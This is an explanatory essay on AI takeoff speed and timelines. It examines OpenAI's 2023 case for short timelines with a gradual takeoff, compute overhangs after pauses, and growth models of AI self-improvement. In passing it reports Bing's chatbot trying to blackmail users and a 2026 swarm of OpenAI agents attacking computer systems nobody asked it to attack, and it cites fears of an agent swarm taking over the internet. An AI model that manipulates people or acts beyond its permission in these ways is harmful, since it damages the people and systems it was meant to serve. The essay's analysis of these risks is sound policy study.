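# Fast versus gradual AI takeoff, and the case for short timelines with step-by-step release

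## What takeoff and timelines mean, and what OpenAI claimed in 2023

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Timelines are researchers' estimates of how soon that period will begin, and takeoff speed refers to how long it will last. In February 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that many people at the company thought the world would be safest if very capable AI came soon and then advanced slowly. They also thought that an early start would help keep the advance slow.

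Takeoff begins with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work, though definitions vary. OpenAI writes of systems "generally smarter than humans". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers reviewed, uses the term for systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Takeoff ends with superintelligence, AI that is far better than the best people in nearly every field, though this term is no easier to define.

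How capable an AI must be to count as AGI affects both the date of AGI and the length of the takeoff. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, notes that people who expect AGI within a year or two are especially likely to have a mild version of it in mind. Under a less demanding definition, AGI arrives sooner and the takeoff lasts longer, because the AI still has a long way to go after it qualifies as AGI. Two forecasters could agree on everything that will happen in the next fifteen years and still give different dates for AGI and different lengths for the takeoff.

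### Four combinations

Nothing in the definitions ties the date to the duration. AGI might come in three years or in thirty, and either way the step to superintelligence might take a decade or a month. Some invented dates make the combinations easier to see:

| | Gradual takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Short timelines** | AGI in 2029, superintelligence in 2035 | AGI in spring 2029, superintelligence that autumn |
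| **Long timelines** | AGI in 2055, superintelligence in 2061 | AGI in spring 2055, superintelligence that autumn |

A gradual takeoff (many authors say "slow") lasts long enough for people to observe, learn and respond, usually years. A fast one lasts from days to about a year. Kokotajlo and Lifland give an example of short timelines in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. They report that their team's median dates for AGI ranged from 2028 to 2035.

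The speed of takeoff changes how people can prepare. If takeoff is fast, as Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, researchers have to finish the theory of alignment (how to make AI systems do what people intend) beforehand, without trial and error. Long timelines would give them decades to do this, but no dangerous system to test the theory on. With short timelines, they would have less time and still no such system. In a gradual takeoff, people don't have to get everything right in advance, but nobody is really in charge, because the usual political and economic competition among many companies and governments decides much of the outcome.

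Long timelines followed by a gradual takeoff would give people the most time. In *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, two outsiders who reconstructed OpenAI's case grant that this is the better option in the abstract. They defend short timelines by arguing that a gradual takeoff is more likely if AGI comes early. The case for short timelines therefore requires takeoff speed to depend on when AGI arrives.

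Takeoff speed and timelines interact in at least one way. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson (2023) modelled the research that AI systems do before AGI and found that counting this work makes AGI arrive sooner. Useful early systems therefore give people something to observe and learn from, but also shorten the time until AGI.

The table leaves out people who expect no takeoff at all. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt that AI threatens human survival hold this view. In her account, they may expect something called AGI very soon, but they think that automating science will only speed research up modestly or keep it from stagnating. Sarma and colleagues describe a related position, that real superintelligence could come a decade or more after AI fully automates research, because limits on hardware or data, or diminishing returns, slow progress.

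### Speed is not smoothness

"Slow takeoff" is ambiguous, since authors use it both for a takeoff that lasts a long time and for one without sudden jumps, which is called continuous. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above the level people would have expected from past progress. Its size is the number of years of past progress that would have produced the same gain. If a score has risen by one point a year and a new system raises it by ten points at once, the discontinuity is ten years. The definition sets no limit on how steep the earlier trend can be.

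Progress on software tasks is both continuous and fast. The research organisation METR tracks it with a measure called the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an AI agent should succeed half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that this horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. A new model can fall exactly on this trend, and so be predictable, even though the horizon grows almost sevenfold a year. At that pace, a one-hour horizon grows in two years to about 48 hours, which is more than a full working week.

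A smooth takeoff may even be faster than a sharp one. In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, Raemon argues that AI contributes to AI research throughout a smooth takeoff, whereas in a sharp one nobody seriously applies it to that research until near the end. Raemon prefers the terms "smooth" and "sharp", and worries that policymakers who hear "slow" will conclude that AGI is far away.

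### Ways to measure a takeoff

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff by how long it takes to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* reproduces his scale, in which a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Much of what people now call a slow takeoff would count as moderate on this scale.

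Bostrom also proposed a formula, which appears in the book summary *Superintelligence 6*:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Suppose an AI does all the work of improving itself, so the effort grows in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, because the easy gains come first, growth is linear. Much of the disagreement over takeoff speed is about whether optimization power or recalcitrance will rise faster.

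In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test based on economic growth. Takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling over four years before it first doubles in a single year. At 3% growth a year, output doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. So even Christiano's slow takeoff includes years of growth at about six times the 3% rate. AI Impacts looked for more abrupt growth in the past, where output doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. They found one apparent case between 4000 and 3000 BC and another, based on sparse records, between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture.

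Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a sudden takeoff, went through Christiano's proposal line by line in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He mainly expects the economy to grow at about 5% a year until everybody dies at once, so the four-year doubling never happens. He argues that weaker systems might be impressive but barely affect output, because regulation and bureaucracy would keep them out of most of the economy. This is a weakness in the measure even if his forecast is wrong. Sarma and colleagues similarly note that the two definitions diverge if capabilities climb quickly inside laboratories before deployment. Takeoff would then be fast by Bostrom's definition, which is based on elapsed time, while the growth statistics looked ordinary.

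Cotra prefers to measure takeoff by progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials, robotics, industrial chemistry and spacecraft. She asks how many years of progress, at the average pace of the last twenty years or so, each calendar year would bring if AI could do all the intellectual work of the scientists in these fields in 2028. On the fast view, AI that improves AI becomes vastly superhuman within months, and then needs only months, weeks or days to produce technologies that would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, the feedback loop also has to run through factories and chip production, so the world takes years to become unrecognisable. Whoever has a six-month lead in AI can probably impose their will on everyone else if it turns into a lead of centuries in weapons, but this is much less likely if it turns into a lead of a year or two.

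Davidson's measure starts earlier, before AGI, with AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value. It ends with AI that could automate all of them. Davidson, whose text the funder Open Philanthropy published, admits that the 20% is fairly arbitrary. A single success such as automated driving could meet a 5% threshold, and by 50% AI may already be transforming the world. Davidson estimated that going from 20% to 100% would take about three years, and that significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, compares this to the face of Mount Everest, where no point is much higher than the point a millimetre away, but the slope is still so steep that you wouldn't want to ski down it.

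### The text of February 2023

OpenAI was moving quickly when the document came out. It had released ChatGPT in late November 2022, had just helped Microsoft launch the Bing chatbot, and was at most a few months from announcing its next large model, GPT-4. Altman is the only named author. In the acknowledgments, he thanks Christiano, Nate Soares, Holden Karnofsky, Helen Toner and others for reviewing a draft, though reviewers don't necessarily agree with what they review.

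Altman arranges the same four combinations in a two-by-two matrix and reports that "many of us" consider short timelines with slow takeoff the "safest quadrant". He gives three reasons. Shorter timelines "seem more amenable to coordination". They would probably also leave "less of a compute overhang", which should keep the takeoff slower. And if AI advances slowly after AGI, people have more time to learn by experiment how to make it safe and to adapt.

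That claim is hedged. It describes what seems likelier to many people at OpenAI and includes no numbers. Altman defines takeoff speed as the speed from the first AGI to more powerful successors, which is closest to Bostrom's measure, but he does not say how many months or years would count as slow.

Compute is the hardware and processing that developers use to train and run AI. A compute overhang is existing compute that nobody is yet using for AI but that someone could quickly switch to it, causing a jump in capability. Altman does not explain how long timelines would create one. Presumably the thought is that chips keep getting better and more plentiful whatever AI developers do, so people who build AGI ten years later start with far more of them. This argument fits deliberate delay far better than slow progress. Developers who hold back for ten years and then rush will find a great deal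 of unused hardware, but much less will be idle if they spend those years working flat out on a hard problem and buying every chip they can afford.

### Four premises

Altman's case rests on four premises. They can fail separately, and the evidence that bears on each is different.

*A gradual takeoff is safer than a fast one.* A textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, gives the standard reason: if developers find a fault in their safety methods, they can correct it before AI becomes much more powerful, and governments and companies have time to coordinate. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* adds a technical reason: developers will probably use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. This works best if the generations are not too far apart in capability, so it depends on takeoff being smooth at least as much as on its being slow. However,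 a gradual takeoff also gives more people access to powerful systems. Yudkowsky also doubts that people would make good use of the warning, which would make the extra time less valuable. He cites Covid, which came in fairly predictable waves, yet rich countries did not rush to build more vaccine factories once they had most of their own doses.

The argument for short timelines depends most on the claim that they reduce the compute overhang and so make a gradual takeoff more likely. A company can choose how fast to build, but it has much less control over how fast AI improves once AI is doing the research. If the overhang is small whatever developers do, or if sudden jumps come from new ideas rather than spare hardware, hurrying gives up time and does little to make takeoff more gradual.

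*Short timelines make coordination easier.* Altman gives no reason for this in his sentence about the safest quadrant, but a footnote elsewhere in the document gives part of one, that AGI seems to require so much compute that the world will know who is working on it. The outsiders' reconstruction adds that in 2023 there were only a handful of leading laboratories, all Western, and that most acknowledged the risks. The argument depends on whether those developers would hold back together, and whether haste might undermine the conditions that make this possible.

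*Releasing AI in steps teaches developers and the public what they need to know.* This premise comes from the body of the document. OpenAI planned to deploy increasingly powerful systems and learn from each, so as to avoid "one shot to get it right" situations. It said gradual change would let people see the benefits and drawbacks, and give governments time to regulate "while the stakes are relatively low". This policy, now usually called iterative deployment, does not require short timelines, since a company could release models in steps over forty years. Alexander pressed this point in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), writing that anyone who wanted society to adjust step by step would release one system, wait until people had adapted and researchers had learned what they could from it, and only then release the next. OpenAI was instead releasing new systems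 every few months.

### When OpenAI expected to slow down

The document qualifies its argument for speed. Altman preferred a slow takeoff but did not count on one. He thought major changes might come surprisingly fast once AI could accelerate its own progress, and that even a transition that began slowly would probably go "pretty quickly in the final stages". He therefore thought it would probably be important for AGI developers to coordinate "to slow down at critical junctures". Slowing down might be important even if alignment did not require it, because society could need time to adapt. A later OpenAI statement on safety was more confident that progress would be smooth. It explicitly assumed no phase changes, an assumption that *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* disputes.

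OpenAI's release policy was also conditional. It said the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment could shift, in which case it would "significantly change" its plans for continuous deployment. The harms included help for malicious actors, social and economic disruption, and the acceleration of an unsafe race. OpenAI also favoured independent audits before release and government insight into very large training runs. It added that it might later be important to get outside review before training starts, and for the most advanced developers to agree to limit how fast the compute for new models grows.

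So a call to slow down near AGI would not by itself contradict what OpenAI wrote in 2023, but it is hard to know when "near" begins. Alexander compared the document to a statement from an oil company promising to do everything environmentalists want as soon as climate change starts to be a real threat, and asked whether anyone would notice a single point at which that happened. The 2023 document sets no threshold for slowing down. OpenAI's founding charter is more specific about a related commitment. It commits the company to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to AGI first, and gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

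## The argument that moving faster now buys a slower takeoff

OpenAI's promise to slow down near AGI does not explain why it should hurry until then. Altman gave his reasons in one sentence, and the two outsiders who reconstructed the case had to fill in many of the steps themselves. They had no contact with OpenAI's leaders and did not fully accept the conclusion. Their version has four steps:

1. A slow, continuous takeoff is safer than a fast or jumpy one.
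2. Such a takeoff is more likely if AGI comes early. Fewer companies are competing, so they can coordinate more easily, and less spare compute has built up.
3. A month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it, so it can make sense to give up several early months for a smaller number of late ones.
4. People can get through a takeoff like this safely. Developers will slow down together once systems are clearly dangerous, and each generation of AI will help researchers align the next.

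The outsiders concede that long timelines with an equally slow takeoff would be better still. But if waiting makes takeoff faster, the realistic choice is between short timelines with a slow takeoff and long timelines with a fast one. They admit that they understood the last step of the argument least well, because it depends mostly on how hard alignment is.

If the argument is right, a leading developer should use spare compute as soon as it becomes available, even though this brings AGI closer, and a cautious company that holds back may be making things more dangerous. Conjecture, an AI safety company, took the opposite view in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), published in the same month as Altman's document. It argued that anyone who sees more than a 10% chance of catastrophe from unaligned AGI should regard speeding up public progress as obviously bad, and that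 exceptions would need much better evidence than people usually offered.

Christiano replied that faster progress now does tend to mean slower progress later, and that this offsets much of the apparent harm of hurrying. His claim is weaker than Altman's because he did not say it offsets all of the harm.

### How a pause could cause a jump

The outsiders list three ways the supply of compute could jump: a breakthrough in chips, a rush of capital, or the end of a moratorium on large training runs. The moratorium is the easiest to quantify. Suppose the compute a developer can use for one training run triples every year, and governments stop large runs for two years while chip makers carry on as before. When the ban ends, a developer can start a run 3 × 3 = 9 times as large as the last one. If better algorithms also make each unit of compute three times as useful every year, the new run is equivalent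 to one 9 × 9 = 81 times as large as the last one, run with the old algorithms.

Without the ban, developers would have reached the same point through several intermediate models, which people could have studied and got used to. After the ban, developers might get there in a single step.

Real growth rates fall on either side of the tripling in this example. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that OpenAI's stock of compute has grown about 2.2-fold a year, or almost fivefold in two years. It also suggests that leading laboratories may still increase the compute in their training runs fivefold a year, or 25-fold in two.

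One reader reached far larger figures in a comment on the 2023 essay *Against "argument from overhang risk"*. The reader imagined a three-year pause in which Nvidia releases three generations of graphics cards, each four times as good as the last, so that the same money buys 64 times as much compute. Equal gains from algorithms raise the multiple to 4,096, and if companies also double their spending on the largest run each year, it reaches about 32,000. This assumes a new generation every year; with one every two years, the hardware gain is eightfold.

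According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a cap on training compute leads to rapid progress later only if developers can catch up to where they would have been once the cap suddenly ends or they evade it. If governments raise the cap a little each year, the delayed growth doesn't happen all at once. Some other ways of slowing AI, such as making compute more expensive or limiting the spread of research ideas, don't create an overhang.

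Nobody knows how far developers could catch up after a pause. They might return at once to the old trend line, as in the 81-fold example, or they might resume at the old pace from where they stopped, so that a two-year pause delays progress by two years. AI Impacts expects something in between and gives reasons to doubt a full recovery. Developers learn from each run how to do the next, so a run of 10²⁸ calculations would go better for a company that had done one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. A pause interrupts that learning, and it also holds up new models, which bring in revenue, investors, staff and data and speed up research itself.

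Chip purchases would probably fall as well. The main point of the essay *Against "argument from overhang risk"* is that during a pause, developers would want less of nearly everything that goes into better AI, including chips, new factories, research and skilled people. Much of the work also has to happen in sequence, so a company could not quickly make up for lost time by spending more. In the two-year example, if hardware and algorithms each improved 1.5-fold a year during the ban instead of threefold, the jump would be about fivefold rather than 81-fold.

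Readers of the essay doubted that demand would fall so far. They argued that Nvidia also sells to gamers, that companies would want more chips to run the models they already had, and that existing commitments would keep hardware research going for a few years. One reader thought a pause covering only the largest training runs would leave about 90% of the overhang problem in place.

Investment in data centres responds to expected income. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, blame a fall in AI shares on doubts about revenue. The advisory firm Gartner had estimated that the industry would spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion from it. A ban on large training runs would presumably lower expected income further, but companies would still earn money from existing models, so they might slow their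 spending on data centres without stopping it.

Developers could also use the chips for other work. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose moving compute from capabilities research to serving customers and safety research, and estimate that a strict version would gain about a year. In their illustration, capabilities research drops from 64% of a company's compute to 19%, while the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. Reallocation doesn't remove the overhang, because a company could quickly move the chips back to capabilities research if the agreement collapsed. Having to turn away paying customers would somewhat deter a company from doing this.

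Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, mentions a more extreme danger, a pause that lasts until dangerous models can run on consumer hardware and nobody can control who uses them. All of this is still mostly theory. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* concludes that there are none.

### Early AGI also leaves room for a jump

Short timelines can also come with a large overhang. If AGI arrives while companies are spending a small part of what they could, they will presumably spend far more once they see what it can do. When Epoch AI made its estimate, OpenAI probably had compute worth over $15 billion, and the trend pointed to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, roughly sixty times as much.

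Companies need time to turn money into working hardware, though. Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time a company needs to get its compute, which would delay the trillion-dollar cluster until about 2035. This supports Altman's case a little, because the makers of an early AGI could not give it sixty times the hardware within weeks. But a gradual takeoff lasts for years, long enough to build many data centres. If AGI comes early, this construction happens during takeoff instead of before it, and may well speed takeoff up.

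The hardware that trained the first AGI could also run many copies of it, because running a model takes much less hardware than training one. A reader of the AI Impacts essay guessed that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 graphics processors and that the model could run on about eight. At that ratio, the chips that trained the first AGI could immediately run 1,250 copies of it, whether it arrived in 2028 or 2048.

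Better algorithms can produce a jump in AI capabilities without new chips. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander guesses at OpenAI's reasoning about this by imagining two AIs, one with an IQ of 200 and one with an IQ of 1,000. People could probably cope with the weaker AI, study it and even get its help with alignment, so they would want as much time as possible before the stronger one arrives. If researchers have already found the easy algorithmic improvements, the weaker AI can advance only by getting more hardware, which is slow, expensive and easy to notice. Otherwise, it can find those improvements itself and advance quickly on the chips it already has.

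That is a reason to do a lot of research on algorithms early, but not to reach AGI early by spending more on hardware, which would leave more of the easy improvements for the AI to find. Both would shorten timelines, but early research would reduce the overhang, while spending more on hardware would increase it.

### The trade in months

Suppose developers delay AGI by *d* months. People gain *d* months before takeoff. If the delay also makes takeoff faster, they lose some months within it, say *k* months for each month of delay. Write *B* for the value of a month before takeoff and *T* for the value of a month during it. The delay is then worth

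*d* × *B* − *k* × *d* × *T*

Hurrying pays only if this is negative, which means that *kT* must be greater than *B*. The length of the delay drops out.

Suppose AGI would arrive in January 2030 and takeoff would last four years. If *k* is one half, a delay of 12 months moves AGI to January 2031 and shortens takeoff to 42 months, so superintelligence arrives in July 2034 instead of January 2034. People have six more months before superintelligence, but six fewer with AGI to study. They would be better off without the delay only if a month of takeoff is worth more than twice as much as a month before AGI.

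| Takeoff months lost per month of delay (*k*) | Hurrying pays only if a takeoff month is worth |
|---|---|
| 1 | more than one earlier month |
| 1/2 | more than 2 earlier months |
| 1/4 | more than 4 earlier months |
| 1/10 | more than 10 earlier months |
| 0 | hurrying never pays |

If developers catch up fully after a delay, superintelligence arrives on the original date and *k* is 1. If they resume at the old pace, takeoff starts later but takes just as long, and *k* is 0. If the pause comes long before AGI, developers who catch up fully would do so before takeoff starts, so the pause would change neither the start of takeoff nor the arrival of superintelligence. On that view, a six-month pause in 2023 would have been useless but fairly harmless, at least as far as the overhang is concerned.

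The argument also depends on how quickly developers could use up an overhang. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* points out that this takes time. If it takes two years, and takeoff would have lasted two years anyway, people have just as much time with powerful models. Many people who worry about overhangs already expect takeoff to last only a couple of years, so they have to believe that developers could use up the spare compute within months.

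Christiano thought a *k* of about one half was very plausible. In his example, making AI look a year more advanced today brings the whole timeline forward by only half a year, because investment, hardware and the training of new researchers also take time. He also thought most of the safety community's work was worth less than a tenth of similar work done close to a catastrophe, though the gap was smaller on average. A tenfold gap would be a strong reason to speed up. Yet Christiano judged that faster progress had probably become harmful on balance around the time of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. With *k* at one half, this suggests he valued the average later month at less than two months in 2023. He added that he might well change his mind in hindsight if good safety work turned out not to have started until researchers had dangerous systems to study.

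One reader of the outsiders' reconstruction objected that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff. If takeoff speed depends almost entirely on the technology, *k* is near zero and the argument for hurrying fails. Another reader replied that hurrying could still be a good bet for someone who doesn't know which kind of world we're in. Suppose hurrying lowers the chance of survival from 1% to 0% in a world where takeoff is fast and alignment is hard, but raises it from 5% to 50% in a world where overhangs matter and alignment is merely tricky. If both worlds are equally likely, hurrying gives a 25% chance of survival and holding back gives 3%.

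The reader made these figures up, and the result depends almost entirely on the rise from 5% to 50%. If hurrying raised survival only to 6% in the favourable world, the two policies would be equally good. Justifying the bet therefore requires a reason to think that using up the overhang has a very large effect, and the evidence on chips and algorithms does not provide one.

### What people would do with the time

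Even with a low *k*, hurrying could make sense if the months before takeoff were nearly worthless. The outsiders give three reasons why later months are worth more. Safety researchers can run experiments on very powerful systems instead of guessing about them. Governments tend to regulate in response to past events, and they need time to draft and pass laws after powerful systems appear. Ordinary people adapt to AI by using it.

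Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) applies a similar argument to the 2023 calls for a pause. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, writes that a pause "made little sense back then" because nobody had a good answer for what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and had little capacity for deception, manipulation or hacking. Studying their alignment, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls the models of 2026 "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spend it on alignment.

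The history of alignment research gives this some support. *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that work that started from theory, before modern language models existed, did very little to show how to align powerful AI. Its examples include the core argument of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Stuart Russell's "assistance game" research, which began in 2016 and which it describes as mostly irrelevant to deep learning. But researchers during a pause in 2023 would have had language models to work with, so the failure of earlier work done without them doesn't show that these researchers would have wasted their time.

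The researchers Alexander consulted for Astral Codex Ten in 2023 said that existing systems already gave them plenty to study, and that they would rather understand these before the next generation came out. More advanced models would probably have helped, but not overwhelmingly. One researcher thought the case for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on. The models of 2023 were also not entirely harmless, since Microsoft's Bing chatbot had tried to blackmail its users.

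Amodei's argument also gives no information about *k*. A pause in 2023 might have achieved little, but this doesn't mean that moving fast in the following years had any benefit. And he is thinking mainly of alignment, whereas governments could have used the months of a pause to hire experts and pass laws. Amodei himself counts time for public deliberation among the benefits of slowing down in 2026.

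Bostrom tries to put a value on waiting. He compares the launch of superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal, and asks when the people now alive should want the operation. In his simplest timing model, they face an annual death rate *m*₀ before the launch and a much lower rate *m*₁ after a successful one, because superintelligence would cure disease and ageing. Safety work meanwhile reduces the risk of a catastrophic launch at a rate *r*. The formula in his appendix implies that people should keep waiting until that risk has fallen to

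(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 1/40 and *m*₁ at 1/1,400, meaning remaining life expectancies of 40 and 1,400 years. If safety work halves the risk every year, waiting is worthwhile until the risk falls to about 3.4%. If safety work reduces it by only a tenth each year, people should go ahead at about 19%, because each further year of waiting loses more lives than it saves. Waiting another year is therefore worthwhile when safety research is moving fast.

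Bostrom expects safety research to move fastest just after AGI becomes technically possible, when researchers could probe the actual system and get its help with the work. He thinks this would bring weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fairly rapid progress. Progress would then return to roughly its pre-AGI pace for several years before becoming very slow. If progress follows this pattern, the best policy is often to pause for some months or a few years at the end, and sometimes to approach AGI faster as well. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which is very close to OpenAI's 2023 position.

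However, these rates of safety progress are assumptions, and Bostrom's reasons for haste go beyond safety. About 170,000 people die every day, and his model counts earlier cures as a benefit of an earlier launch. It leaves out future generations, who would lose the most from a catastrophe. When *Optimal timing for superintelligence* appeared on the forum LessWrong, one commenter complained that in the surgery analogy a utilitarian planner can decide on the operation without asking the patient. The commenter also expected people to quote the paper in favour of acceleration, although Bostrom says the analysis does not by itself support any policy.

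Bostrom's model supports a late pause more than an early rush. He doubts that anyone can do much to change when AGI arrives, because that depends largely on technical difficulty and competition. Company leaders and policymakers may have more choice about how long to wait before deploying AGI. He also warns that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help.

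Others doubt that a year or two at the end would be enough. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, even if AI helps with the safety research, and wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible. If Lifland is right, the total time available matters more than how many late months are gained for each early month given up. With *k* at one half, giving up four years before takeoff adds two years within it, which leaves people two fewer years in total to reduce a risk that may take ten years to address.

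Work done before takeoff can also make the months during takeoff more useful. The critic who wrote about overhangs pointed out that much of the work on AI capabilities has to happen in sequence, and the same is true of safety. Training a researcher, setting up a competent regulator or negotiating a treaty takes years, and a three-year takeoff may be too short to start any of these from scratch. The formula leaves out this dependence because it uses a fixed exchange rate between months before takeoff and months during it.

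### Whether the saved time would still be there

Critics accused OpenAI of "burning timeline", meaning that it was using up the time alignment researchers had left before superintelligence. Alexander illustrates the idea in Astral Codex Ten with forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus. In 2022, forecasters expected superintelligence around 2043, which left researchers about twenty years. By early 2023 they expected it in 2031, which left eight. Alexander thought the change in the forecast was probably an overreaction, but that the chatbots had still left researchers with less time, even though the chatbots themselves weren't dangerous.

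He then offers two more arguments that OpenAI might have had in mind, neither of which depends on a compute overhang. One is about the race between companies. Suppose careful developers are two years ahead of careless ones. They can use this lead only once, by slowing down until the others catch up. Slowing down now would give researchers two more years with weak models, while slowing down just before AI becomes dangerous would give them two years with the models that matter. So the careful developers should keep going at full speed and slow down later.

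The problem with this argument is that a lead is hard to keep. Alexander notes that DeepMind thought it had one until OpenAI caught up. Within months of OpenAI's language models, Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable ones, and small start-ups soon matched its image generator, DALL-E. He concluded that everyone had moved forward together. Three years later, Bostrom found it unclear who was ahead and put any lead at a few months. A company that gives up years to save a lead of a few months loses more time than it gains. Amodei admits to part of the problem in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He writes that Anthropic has more influence on its competitors' safety practices when it is in front, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

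Alexander also suggests that an alarming accident might persuade people to act. If a misbehaving AI frightens everyone five years before superintelligence, they have time for a serious response, but five months may be too short. Going faster now might lengthen the time between the accident and superintelligence. An accident of roughly this sort happened in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei gives it as one of two reasons for wanting to slow down. But he also fears that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, in which case the warning did not come very early.

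Alexander thinks giving up time now for a slower takeoff makes sense only if three conditions hold, and he is sceptical of all three. Giving up time now has to actually add time later, a little of that later time has to be worth a lot of time now, and everyone has to do their part when it comes. AI companies would need to use their lead for safety work just when it could make them the most money, and governments would need to respond sensibly to a crisis.

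Hurrying is harder to justify if people might not use the takeoff months well. Suppose they do so with probability *p*, and the months are otherwise worth nothing. Hurrying is then worthwhile only if *pkT* is greater than *B*. If *p* and *k* are both one half, a well-used month of takeoff has to be worth more than four earlier months, instead of the two required if good use were certain.

### Who gains from the argument

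AI companies have an interest in believing that building AI quickly is the safe thing to do. Alexander considers whether OpenAI is a normal corporation that wants to make money and publishes nice-sounding statements to defuse criticism. He resists this conclusion, partly because OpenAI had talked about safety since it was founded, but he thinks the company had never properly explained why it started a race. Amodei's view that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little deserves similar caution, because Anthropic was building its own models at the time.

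By 2026, however, the leading companies also had something to gain from going slower. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, accepts that their calls for a slower pace may be sincere but argues that a slowdown would also help them strategically. Hsiao (2026), in *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race*, argues that a coordinated slowdown would ease some of the financial strain on laboratories, which have to fund successive rounds of research while buying enough infrastructure to serve their customers. Hsiao adds that no public evidence shows this to be their motive. If self-interest were enough to discredit the case for speed in 2023, it would also discredit the case for slowing down in 2026, and neither motive affects how many months a delay would shorten takeoff by.

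## What growth models say about takeoff speed

How much a delay shortens takeoff depends on what drives takeoff. Economists study this with growth models, equations that describe how research effort turns into better technology. Unlike most products, such as wheat or drugs, AI can do research itself. Better AI adds to the research workforce, which then builds better AI, and growth models help show whether this loop speeds up or slows down.

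The loop is often called recursive self-improvement, but the term has several meanings. According to a METR research note (2026), some writers use it for any feedback from AI into AI research, which has existed for years. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI that improves itself with no people involved. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the note, avoids the term and addresses the narrower question of whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stayed fixed.

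### The return to research

Software efficiency is how much capability developers get from a given amount of compute. According to Cunningham and colleagues, by 2026 developers needed about 1/700 as much training to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model.

The return to research, *r*, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. If *r* is 2, doubling the effort makes software four times as efficient. If *r* is ½, the effort has to quadruple for efficiency to double.

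Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each doubling of efficiency takes more work than the last. But once AI does all the research, each doubling also doubles the workforce, because the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Progress accelerates if the workforce grows faster than the amount of work each doubling takes.

Suppose AI has just taken over all the research and the first doubling takes a year. There are then twice as many workers for the second doubling. If *r* is 2, the second doubling takes about 1.4 times as much work, so they finish in 8.5 months. If *r* is 1, it takes twice as much work, so they need another 12 months. If *r* is ½, it takes four times as much work, so they need two years.

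| Months for each doubling | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 2 | 12 | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | 3 | 34 |
| *r* = 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 60 |
| *r* = ½ | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 | 192 | 372 |

Progress never stops in the bottom row, but the fifth doubling takes 16 years. In the top row, the doublings get so short that an infinite number of them fit into about 41 months. Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only for this mathematical case, in which capabilities become infinite in finite time. Real software would run into limits first, and *r* would fall as the software approached them.

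*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. The paper, whose co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff from OpenAI and Anthropic, calculates that if *r* stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would be ten times faster than today within about a year and a half of full automation.

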